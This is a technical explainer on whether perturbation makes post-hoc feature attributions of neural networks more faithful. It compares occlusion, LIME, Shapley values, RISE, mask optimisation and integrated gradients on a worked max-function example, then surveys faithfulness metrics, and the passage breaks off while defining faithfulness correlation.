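# Does data perturbation make post-hoc explanations of neural networks more faithful?

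## What is a post-hoc explanation, and when is it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced after training and without changing the model. The model is usually a neural network, and people can't read the reason for a decision from its millions or billions of learned numbers. The most common post-hoc explanations score each part of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review, by how much it contributed to the output. Many methods for computing these scores rely on perturbation, which means deliberately changing the input or the numbers inside the network to see how the output responds.

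The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model whose structure shows how it reaches its predictions, such as a decision tree. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) call this the intrinsic approach in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They note that companies tend to pick an off-the-shelf network first and think about explaining it afterwards, so in practice most explanations are post-hoc.

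### From input to class scores

A neural network can be trained to classify photographs of scenes into ten classes, such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. A photograph of a bamboo forest with a dog in it enters the network as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers, typically sets the negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The numbers a hidden layer produces for a photograph are its activations, and together they form an intermediate representation of that photograph. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Often a final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

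Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class tends to get the highest score on labelled examples. It doesn't specify which part of the photograph the network has to use, so that still needs to be explained.

Text classifiers work similarly. Given the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a sentiment classifier turns each word into a list of numbers. Its hidden layers mix information between positions, so the activations at "thin" also depend on "plot". The classifier then outputs two scores, one for positive sentiment and one for negative.

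An attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. For the review, it might give "superb" a large positive score, "thin" a negative one and "the" almost nothing. For the photograph, it has one score per pixel or region, which software usually draws as a heat map over the picture. Some methods return only a selection of words, called a rationale, without scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that people commonly turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the few highest-scoring features.

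Computing an attribution also requires choosing which output to explain, such as the predicted class's probability or its raw score before the softmax. These can behave differently because a class's probability rises when the scores of the other classes fall, even if its own score stays the same.

### The gradient as an attribution

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a model where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is linear:

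$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is a constant. If a pixel has weight 3, raising its value by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3. So the size of a pixel's weight is a reasonable measure of its importance.

A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

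The vector $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. It has the same role as the weights in the linear model, but only near this image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes $w$ in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image they called a saliency map.

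This approximation can mislead because a gradient describes very small changes, while people usually want to know about a large one ("did the dog matter?"). Suppose a score equals $a + b$ but cannot exceed 1, and both features currently equal 1. Changing either feature slightly leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. Removing one feature also leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Whether $a$ mattered therefore depends on which change one has in mind, and computing the gradient more accurately does not resolve this.

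One can also take the gradient at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, does this with the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of coarse maps that keep the rough layout of the image. It averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The resulting heat map is blurrier than a pixel-level one but usually less noisy.

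### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can therefore be plausible but unfaithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful heat map as one that highlights every region that substantially influences the model's output, and no others.

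The dog in the bamboo forest is an example of the second failure. It comes from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019). Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object into each of ten kinds of scene, producing 100,000 images, and trained a network to name the scene. Dogs appear equally often in every scene, so a dog carries no information about the right answer. The network classified 94.0% of test images correctly with the objects in place and 95.5% with the objects removed. When the objects were kept and the scene was painted grey, it got 9.8%, about what guessing would give. The network therefore relies on the background, and the object is at most a slight hindrance.

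A slight hindrance is still an effect, and a map might reflect it, so Yang and Kim ran a stricter test. Using a network trained on scenes without objects, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the class scores were nearly the same with or without it, though it still looked like a dog. Adding this dog should barely change a faithful map. But for every method they tried except the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, the attribution in the dog's region rose markedly on over 80% of the images. A viewer who saw the dog highlighted would probably find the map sensible, since the dog is the most noticeable thing in the picture, and wrongly conclude that it mattered to the network's prediction.

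An explanation can also be faithful but look implausible. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks on images where a coloured square in the corner indicated the class. A map that highlights the corner looks absurd to anyone who expects the network to recognise the object, but it can accurately describe a network that has learned to use the square.

Judging saliency maps by how well they cover the object reveals little about the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) added noise to the object and to the background to measure how much each classifier depended on one relative to the other. The classifiers differed widely, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped the object to about the same degree.

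The difference has practical consequences. Shanklin and colleagues give the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and of American lenders, who must by law state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and an explanation of it; a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge.

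Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to depend on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They counted a network as dependent only if adding the signal to other images pushed over 85% of them into the associated class. When the tag was in the image, these networks' attribution maps highlighted it. But maps from networks that ignored the tag highlighted it too, scoring above 0.4 for similarity to the map a tag-dependent network should produce, on an index where two random images score far below 0.1. The team then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those not warned about a possible shortcut, people who saw only the predictions gave the faulty classifier a median of 4. Those who also saw attribution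 maps gave it a median of 3, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it.

Even an accurate map is limited because it scores only the pixels that are present, so it can't show that an error was caused by something absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows, and the network learned to identify sheep by the square. It then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. When Grad-CAM was applied to one of these mistakes, it highlighted the sheep, although the cause of the error was the missing square.

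### Why there is usually no answer key

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its answers with the correct labels. They have no such labels for an attribution, because nobody knows which features mattered to the network, which is why they need the attribution.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because they don't know how the model reached its output, and that their judgments measure plausibility instead. Outlines that people draw around the object in an image have the same problem, because they mark what the model should use. When the model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation may well have to point outside the outline.

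An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the others, so their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

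Researchers can still test an explanation by its consequences. If a map gives a region a high score, removing that region should change the model's output. Every such test depends on assumptions about what counts as removal and which changes matter. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard measures can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the idea of faithfulness itself, which leaves open several choices that anyone defining a measure has to make. That seems right, and it means that "more faithful" is always relative to a test. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and it is useful to know how wrong it is, and for which models and inputs.

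Experiments like Yang and Kim's address the lack of known correct explanations by constructing data for which part of the correct explanation is known beforehand. The drawback is that the networks and images are artificial.

### Three uses of perturbation

Perturbation comes into this subject in three places, and discussions often slide from one to another.

One use of perturbation is to make an explanation. For the photograph, this means covering one part with a grey square, running the network again, and recording how far the score for "bamboo forest" falls. Repeating this for every part gives a set of falls, which is an attribution. For the review, deleting "superb" might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.4, which gives that word a score of 0.5. This method needs no access to the inside of the network, but it does need a replacement value for the removed feature, such as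 grey, blur or zero.

Researchers also use perturbation to test existing explanations, however they were produced. They take an attribution, such as a gradient map made without altering any images, remove the features with the highest scores and check whether the output falls as expected. They may alter the image in the same way as above, but now they do it to evaluate the scores. If the attribution was itself made by covering regions, the test closely resembles the method that produced it, so a good result is weaker evidence than it appears. Both uses share the weakness that an altered image, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it, may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

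The remaining use is to train the model on altered inputs so that it learns to handle missing pieces. Madsen and colleagues see this as a way to make removal tests fair, and cite work that has done so with language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their architecture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by making this training part of its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a given family of input changes to within a set tolerance, and the model's training covered changes of that family. However, this training alters the network, so the resulting explanations describe the altered network and may not apply to the original.

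Whether perturbation makes explanations more faithful can therefore depend on how it is used. Better-chosen perturbations might improve the attributions themselves, or only the tests of them. Training on altered inputs can even improve a model while its explanations get worse by the usual measure, as Dembinsky and colleagues found. They used images of clothing against photographic backgrounds and planted various shortcuts in the training set. Training the network so that its gradient maps matched the outline of the clothing raised the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy when the shortcut no longer worked by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing removed, which is perturbation in the third sense, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network depend more on the clothing.

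They then scored the explanations with a perturbation test, and the scores often fell for the networks trained on clothing alone. The scores fell for all six explanation methods in the setting where the background had matched the class in 95% of training images. Three of these methods work by perturbing the input themselves.

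## How is an explanation built from perturbed inputs?

Most methods that perturb the input follow the same steps. An analyst divides the input into features, such as pixels, regions or words, and chooses what will replace a removed feature. Software then generates masks, which specify which features to keep and which to replace. It runs the network on each masked input and combines the outputs into one score per feature.

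Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 published methods into this recipe. They define a method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks (such as the probability of one class or the error on the true label), and how it summarises each feature's effect. Any option for one choice works with any option for the others, and they combined options to build more than 60 new methods.

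Some notation makes the methods easier to compare. Let $x$ be the input, $D$ the set of its $d$ features, $S$ the features a mask keeps, and $r$ the replacement values. The output with only $S$ kept is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the removed features. A tiny model will serve as an example throughout: $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with zero as the replacement value. It has four possible masks. The output is 1 if the mask keeps both features, 1 if it keeps either one alone, and 0 if it keeps neither. A network that recognises a bamboo forest from either of two clumps of bamboo would behave in the same way, since one clump is enough and the second adds nothing.

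### Features and replacement values

Pixels are usually too many and too small to remove one by one, so image methods often group them into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Text methods usually work with words. The grouping affects the result. If the analyst treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a single feature, removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0, whereas removing either of them separately changes nothing.

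A network normally needs a value in every input position, so removing a feature means overwriting it. The simple options are:

- zero, which is black in a photograph, or the average colour if preprocessing has centred the colours on their mean
- a constant such as grey, or a mean taken over the dataset, the super-pixel or its neighbours
- a blurred copy of the region
- random noise
- for text, a mask token, a placeholder that some language models see during training
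- for text, deleting the token, which also shortens the sentence and shifts the later words.

A mask can also remove a feature partially. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel $u$ a mask value $m(u)$ between 0 and 1. If the replacement is a constant colour $\mu_0$, the pixel becomes $m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu_0$. If the replacement is noise, a random value takes the place of $\mu_0$. If the pixel is blurred instead, the mask controls the width of the blur, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

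None of these options is neutral. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring doesn't fully remove large, smooth features such as mountains. Ideally, one would average the model's output over all the values the missing features could plausibly take. Replacing those features with their means gives the same result if the features are independent and the model is linear, but linear models rarely need explanations. In the max example, a replacement value of 1 would leave every masked input identical to the original, so no feature would appear to matter. Other methods replace missing features with values from real examples or with generated content.

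### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks, scores a feature by the fall in the output when that feature alone is missing:

$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

In the max example, this gives $1 - 1 = 0$ for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The scores correctly measure the effect of removing one feature while the other is present. They don't mean that neither feature matters, because removing both lowers the output to 0. Photographs have a lot of this redundancy. Covering one clump of bamboo may barely affect the score for "bamboo forest" if bamboo fills the rest of the picture.

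Occlusion needs only one run per feature, plus one for the original. For images, people often slide a square across the picture instead of using fixed regions. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compared its own method with this approach, using a 64-by-64 square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224 image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs. The size of the square matters for the same reason as the grouping of features: a square large enough to cover both clumps would show a fall that a smaller one misses.

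### Fitting a linear model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes several features at once and fits a surrogate model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it for any classifier. For a photograph it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into super-pixels, and write each mask as a list $z$ of ones (keep) and zeros (remove). The original photograph is all ones.
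2. Draw random masks. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the number of features to keep at random, then choose which ones.
3. Grey out the removed super-pixels, run the network and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each mask a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight shrinks.
5. Fit a linear function $g(z) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i z_i$ to the recorded outputs by minimising the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(v(z) - g(z))^2$, where $v(z)$ is the output for mask $z$.

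The slopes $b_i$ are the attribution. To keep the attribution readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ features to have non-zero slopes. They choose those features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small slopes to exactly zero. With these settings, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes in 2016.

The max example is small enough to use all four masks. Suppose first that they have equal weight. The output averages 1 over the two masks that keep $x_1$ and 0.5 over the two that remove it, so the slope of $x_1$ is 0.5. The slope of $x_2$ is the same, and the intercept is 0.25. At the original input, the surrogate predicts $0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25$, but the model outputs 1. The surrogate's predictions for the other three masks are also off by 0.25, because a linear function can't level off once one feature is present.

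Unequal weights change the slopes. If each removed feature halves a mask's weight, both slopes fall from 0.5 to 0.33. If each removal cuts the weight to a tenth, they fall to about 0.09. As the weight of distant masks goes to zero, so do the slopes, and LIME then agrees with occlusion. In this example, whether the features appear to matter depends on the width $\sigma$, which is not determined by the model.

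Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, report that standard implementations measure distance by the cosine between a mask and the all-ones mask. This distance depends only on how many super-pixels the mask removes, not on how much the picture changes. With their width of 0.25, a mask that removes half of the super-pixels has about a quarter of the original's weight. They instead tried measures of visual similarity on 70 ImageNet photographs and corrupted copies for which the network's top two classes stayed the same. The average squared difference between the explanations of a photograph and its copy fell from 1,181 to 739 with one measure and 756 with another. The explanations became steadier, but a steady explanation can still be unfaithful.

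LIME can still expose real problems. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One of the highest-scoring words was "Posting", which comes from the message header. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two limits of the method. An explanation based on keeping and removing super-pixels can't account for a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't located in any one patch. And if the model is far from linear even near the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful. The surrogate's error on the sampled masks gives some warning of this, and the paper suggests showing it to the user.

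### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the output. Start with every feature removed and restore them one at a time in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

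The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random ordering. In the max example, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each scores 0.5. For any model, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the original and empty inputs, which is 1 in this example.

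Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME, Shapley values and several other methods all explain an output as a constant plus a sum of feature scores. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The constant and the scores must add up to the model's output. A feature absent from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall.

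The proof takes $v$ as given. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that the result leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. Each way of removing features gives one set of Shapley values, so the theorem can't determine which way is right.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with human judgement. In one story, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved on a quiz. They got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so the profit was $5. This is the max function again, and the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, while occlusion would give 1, 0 and 0. In the other story, a patient had a sickness score of 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, and occlusion gives −3 and −3. People's answers agreed much better with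 Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. The participants knew how the money or the sickness score was worked out, so they were judging how to divide credit sensibly. Their answers are therefore evidence more about what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than about faithfulness.

Exact Shapley values require the output for all $2^d$ masks. A photograph with 50 super-pixels has more than a quadrillion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets around this by turning the calculation into a LIME-style regression on a sample of masks, at the price of sampling error. A mask that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features has the weight

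$$\pi(k) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d - k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full mask and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. If the regression uses every mask, its slopes are the Shapley values. In the max example, the intercept must be 0 and the slopes must add up to 1, so by symmetry each is 0.5. The unweighted fit has the same slopes, but the surrogate is now exact at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, and predicts 0.5 for each single feature, where the model outputs 1.

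*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of approximating a function near a point. Each case is defined by the type of surrogate, the distribution of perturbations and the measure of error. Covert and colleagues work out other cases. If only the full mask and the masks with one feature missing have any weight, an ordinary linear fit reproduces occlusion. If all masks have equal weight, the slopes of the fit are Banzhaf values, another way of dividing credit from game theory, which averages over all subsets of the other features instead of all orders. Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide when there are two features. For the maximum of three features at $(1, 1, 1)$, the Shapley values are one third each and the Banzhaf values are one quarter each, so the Banzhaf values add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

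### Averaging over random masks

RISE skips the regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over the random masks $M$ that keep it:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so the replacement value is zero. In practice they run the network on thousands of masked copies, multiply each mask by the probability it produced, and add up the results. They used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

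RISE makes each mask by filling a 7-by-7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and cropping it at a random position. The masks therefore have soft edges. Switching pixels on and off independently would give far too many possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output. In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map traced that detection to the one black sheep.

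In the max example, with each feature kept half of the time, the output is 1 whenever the mask keeps $x_1$ or $x_2$, so RISE gives both features a score of 1. A third feature that the model ignores would score 0.75, the average output over the masks that keep it, whereas occlusion and Shapley values would both give it zero. A RISE score is thus meaningful only in comparison with the other scores on the same map. As Covert and colleagues note, RISE leaves out the masks that remove the feature being scored. Subtracting the average output over those masks would turn RISE scores into Banzhaf values, which here are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

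### Searching for a single mask

Another approach is to look for one mask that has a large effect while covering little of the image. Fong and Vedaldi set this up in two ways. In the deletion game, the aim is to remove as little as possible while making the output collapse:

$$\min_m\; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m(u)) + f(\Phi(x; m))$$

Here $\Phi(x; m)$ is the masked image and $\lambda$ is the penalty for removing a pixel. In the preservation game, the goal is to keep as little of the image as possible while the output stays high, so the penalty applies to kept pixels and the sign of $f$ is reversed. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust them. The main experiments used 300 steps.

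For the max example, take $\lambda = 0.4$. The deletion game minimizes an objective that equals 1 when no feature is removed, 1.4 when one is removed and 0.8 when both are removed, so the best mask removes both and marks both as important. In the preservation game, the best mask keeps exactly one feature, so it marks only that one as important, and the choice between the two is arbitrary. The result also depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, removing both features raises the deletion objective to 1.2, so the best mask removes nothing.

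An optimiser may also find masks that exploit the network's quirks. When Fong and Vedaldi first tried this, one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another left a pole in place but added sharp artefacts to the sky, which were enough to ruin the prediction. To prevent this, they optimised a coarse mask and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes within it, and shifted it at random by a few pixels. The resulting masks could suppress the output more than other maps did. On a photograph of a truck, an earlier method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box there raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it substantially. This result counts against the earlier map, but the learned mask had been optimised for this test.

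Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi later removed the penalty weight $\lambda$. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), they fix the area of the mask in advance and search the smooth masks of that area for the one that gives the highest output. They repeat the search for different areas to find the smallest area that keeps the output above a chosen threshold, and call its mask extremal. In the max example with a threshold of 1, the smallest area is half of the input, and again either half works.

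The published code for their method, Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, also has a dual option, which rewards a high output from the kept part and a low output from the rest. This removes the ambiguity in the example, because the output from the rest is low only if the mask keeps both features.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, changes all features together and by degrees. It needs a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, which has the same role as a replacement value. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, computes the gradient at many points along the way, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in each feature:

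$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 points along the line as typical. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, because the change in the output from $x'$ to $x$ is the sum of the small changes that each feature causes at each point.

This helps with the score $a + b$ capped at 1, whose plain gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero for both features. Along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the gradient for each feature is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5.

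Integrated gradients has trouble with the max function because the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ runs along $x_1 = x_2$, where the function has a kink and no well-defined gradient. Occasional kinks are harmless, but here the whole line is one, so the scores depend on how the software breaks ties. The scores are also unbalanced off the line. At $(1, 0.9)$, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0 because the first is larger along the entire path, whereas the Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45. The capped sum and the max function have identical outputs on the four on-off masks, so methods that use only those masks can't distinguish them. Integrated gradients can, because it uses the points in between.

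The reference input affects the result as much as a replacement value does. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. The two features score 0.5 each with the reference $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 with the reference $(1, 0)$, because only the second feature changes between that reference and the input. With a black reference image, any pixel that is already black scores zero, even if the network's output depends on that pixel being black. One variant, expected gradients, averages over many references drawn from the training data.

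### Why the methods disagree

The methods produce the following scores for the same model, input and replacement value.

| Method | What it measures | $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in output when only this feature is missing | 0, 0 |
| Unweighted linear fit | Best straight-line summary of all four masks | 0.5, 0.5 (intercept 0.25) |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | Average effect of restoring this feature, over all orders | 0.5, 0.5 |
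| RISE | Average output when the mask keeps this feature | 1, 1 |
| Deletion mask ($\lambda = 0.4$) | Least removal that makes the output collapse | both |
| Preservation mask ($\lambda = 0.4$) | Smallest part that keeps the output high | either one |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient added up along the line from $(0, 0)$ | depends on tie-breaking |

These results have no sampling error, since four masks cover every case. The methods measure different things about the same model, so more computation wouldn't bring their results closer. Explanation methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

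Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements between methods to five choices: how to define a feature's absence, which reference input to use, which path to take from it to the input being explained, which distribution to draw perturbations from, and, for methods that pass scores backwards through the layers, which rule to use for dividing those scores. They conclude that when two methods differ in these choices, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model.

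If every feature added a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others, occlusion, Shapley values and a linear fit with any sensible weights would all return that amount. So when these methods disagree under the same replacement value, the features must interact in the model. Comparing their results can also reveal the kind of interaction. For example, either feature is enough in $\max(x_1, x_2)$, while $x_1 x_2$ needs both. At $(1, 1)$, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, but occlusion gives 0 and 0 for the first and 1 and 1 for the second.

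## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

Occlusion gives $(0, 0)$ and Shapley values give $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the same prediction of $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Researchers have many tests for comparing such attributions against the model. These tests use different altered inputs and different criteria for success, and here those differences are enough to change which attribution scores better.

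As before, $D$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when a mask keeps only the features in $S$. An attribution gives feature $i$ the score $a_i$.

### Tests of a selection or a ranking

Two common measures apply to a selection $R$ of features, such as a few highlighted words in a review:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(R)$$

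Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain, so lower is better: a low value means that the features suffice. To apply the measures to an attribution, people take its highest-scoring features as $R$. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 and averaged them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

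Suppose an explanation of the max example selects only $x_1$. Its sufficiency is $1 - 1 = 0$, which is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is also $1 - 1 = 0$, which is the worst possible for this model. Both results are correct, because $x_1$ is enough to produce the output, but removing it leaves the output unchanged while $x_2$ is still there. So whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether it is meant to show that $x_1$ is enough for the output or that $x_1$ is needed for it.

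Deletion and insertion test a whole ranking. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features, the areas under the two curves are, up to details of how software adds up the points,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(D \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(T_k)$$

With a good ranking, the output drops sharply early in deletion and recovers early in insertion, so a lower deletion area and a higher insertion area are better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced both tests along with RISE, set deleted pixels to zero but began insertion from a blurred copy of the image. Many papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area as a single score.

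In the max example, with zero as the replacement value in both tests, the output goes 1, 1, 0 during deletion and 0, 1, 1 during insertion, whichever feature comes first. Both areas are 2/3 for every attribution, so these tests can't distinguish between attributions.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every $k$. With the same replacement values, average comprehensiveness equals $v(D)$ minus the deletion area, and average sufficiency equals $v(D)$ minus the insertion area. Text and image research therefore use much the same measures under different names. All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores, so $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ always get the same result.

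### Tests of the scores themselves

Infidelity also takes the size of the scores into account. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the mean squared gap between the output changes that an attribution predicts and the changes that occur:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top} a - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

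Here $I$ is a random perturbation, and a lower value of the measure is better. The scores are per unit of change in the input, so $I^{\top} a$ is the predicted fall in the output. In the max example, removing a feature lowers its value by 1, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' scores.

There are three possible removals: $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone, or both. The output falls by 0, 0 and 1 respectively. If the test draws each removal equally often, the infidelity is

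$$\tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[a_1^2 + a_2^2 + (a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

This is 1/3 for occlusion's scores and 1/6 for the Shapley values. The lowest possible value is 1/9, at $(1/3, 1/3)$, which neither method gives. Even the best attribution has some error because no sum of fixed scores can match all three falls. Drawing the removals differently changes the winner:

| Removals in the test | Infidelity of $(0, 0)$ | Infidelity of $(1/3, 1/3)$ | Infidelity of $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
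|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| All three equally often | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Always both features | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens for any model. Occlusion has the lowest infidelity if the test removes one feature at a time, the gradient if it makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values if it draws masks with KernelSHAP's weights. If the test always moves the whole input to one reference input, every attribution that adds up to the total change in the output is equally good, however it divides that total. In the last row of the table, $(1, 0)$ would also have an infidelity of 0.

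They found the same thing in experiments. They removed random squares from small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and computed the attribution that minimises infidelity under those perturbations. It scored 2.27, compared with 5.78 for KernelSHAP and 15.99 for the gradient multiplied by the input. When they drew the perturbations with the Shapley weights instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. A claim that a method has the lowest infidelity therefore means very little unless it specifies the distribution of perturbations.

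Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in 2020, asks only that the predicted and observed changes rise and fall together. It draws random subsets $S$ of a fixed size $n$ and computes

$$\mathrm{corr}_{|S| = n}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; v(D) - v(D \setminus S)\Bigr)$$

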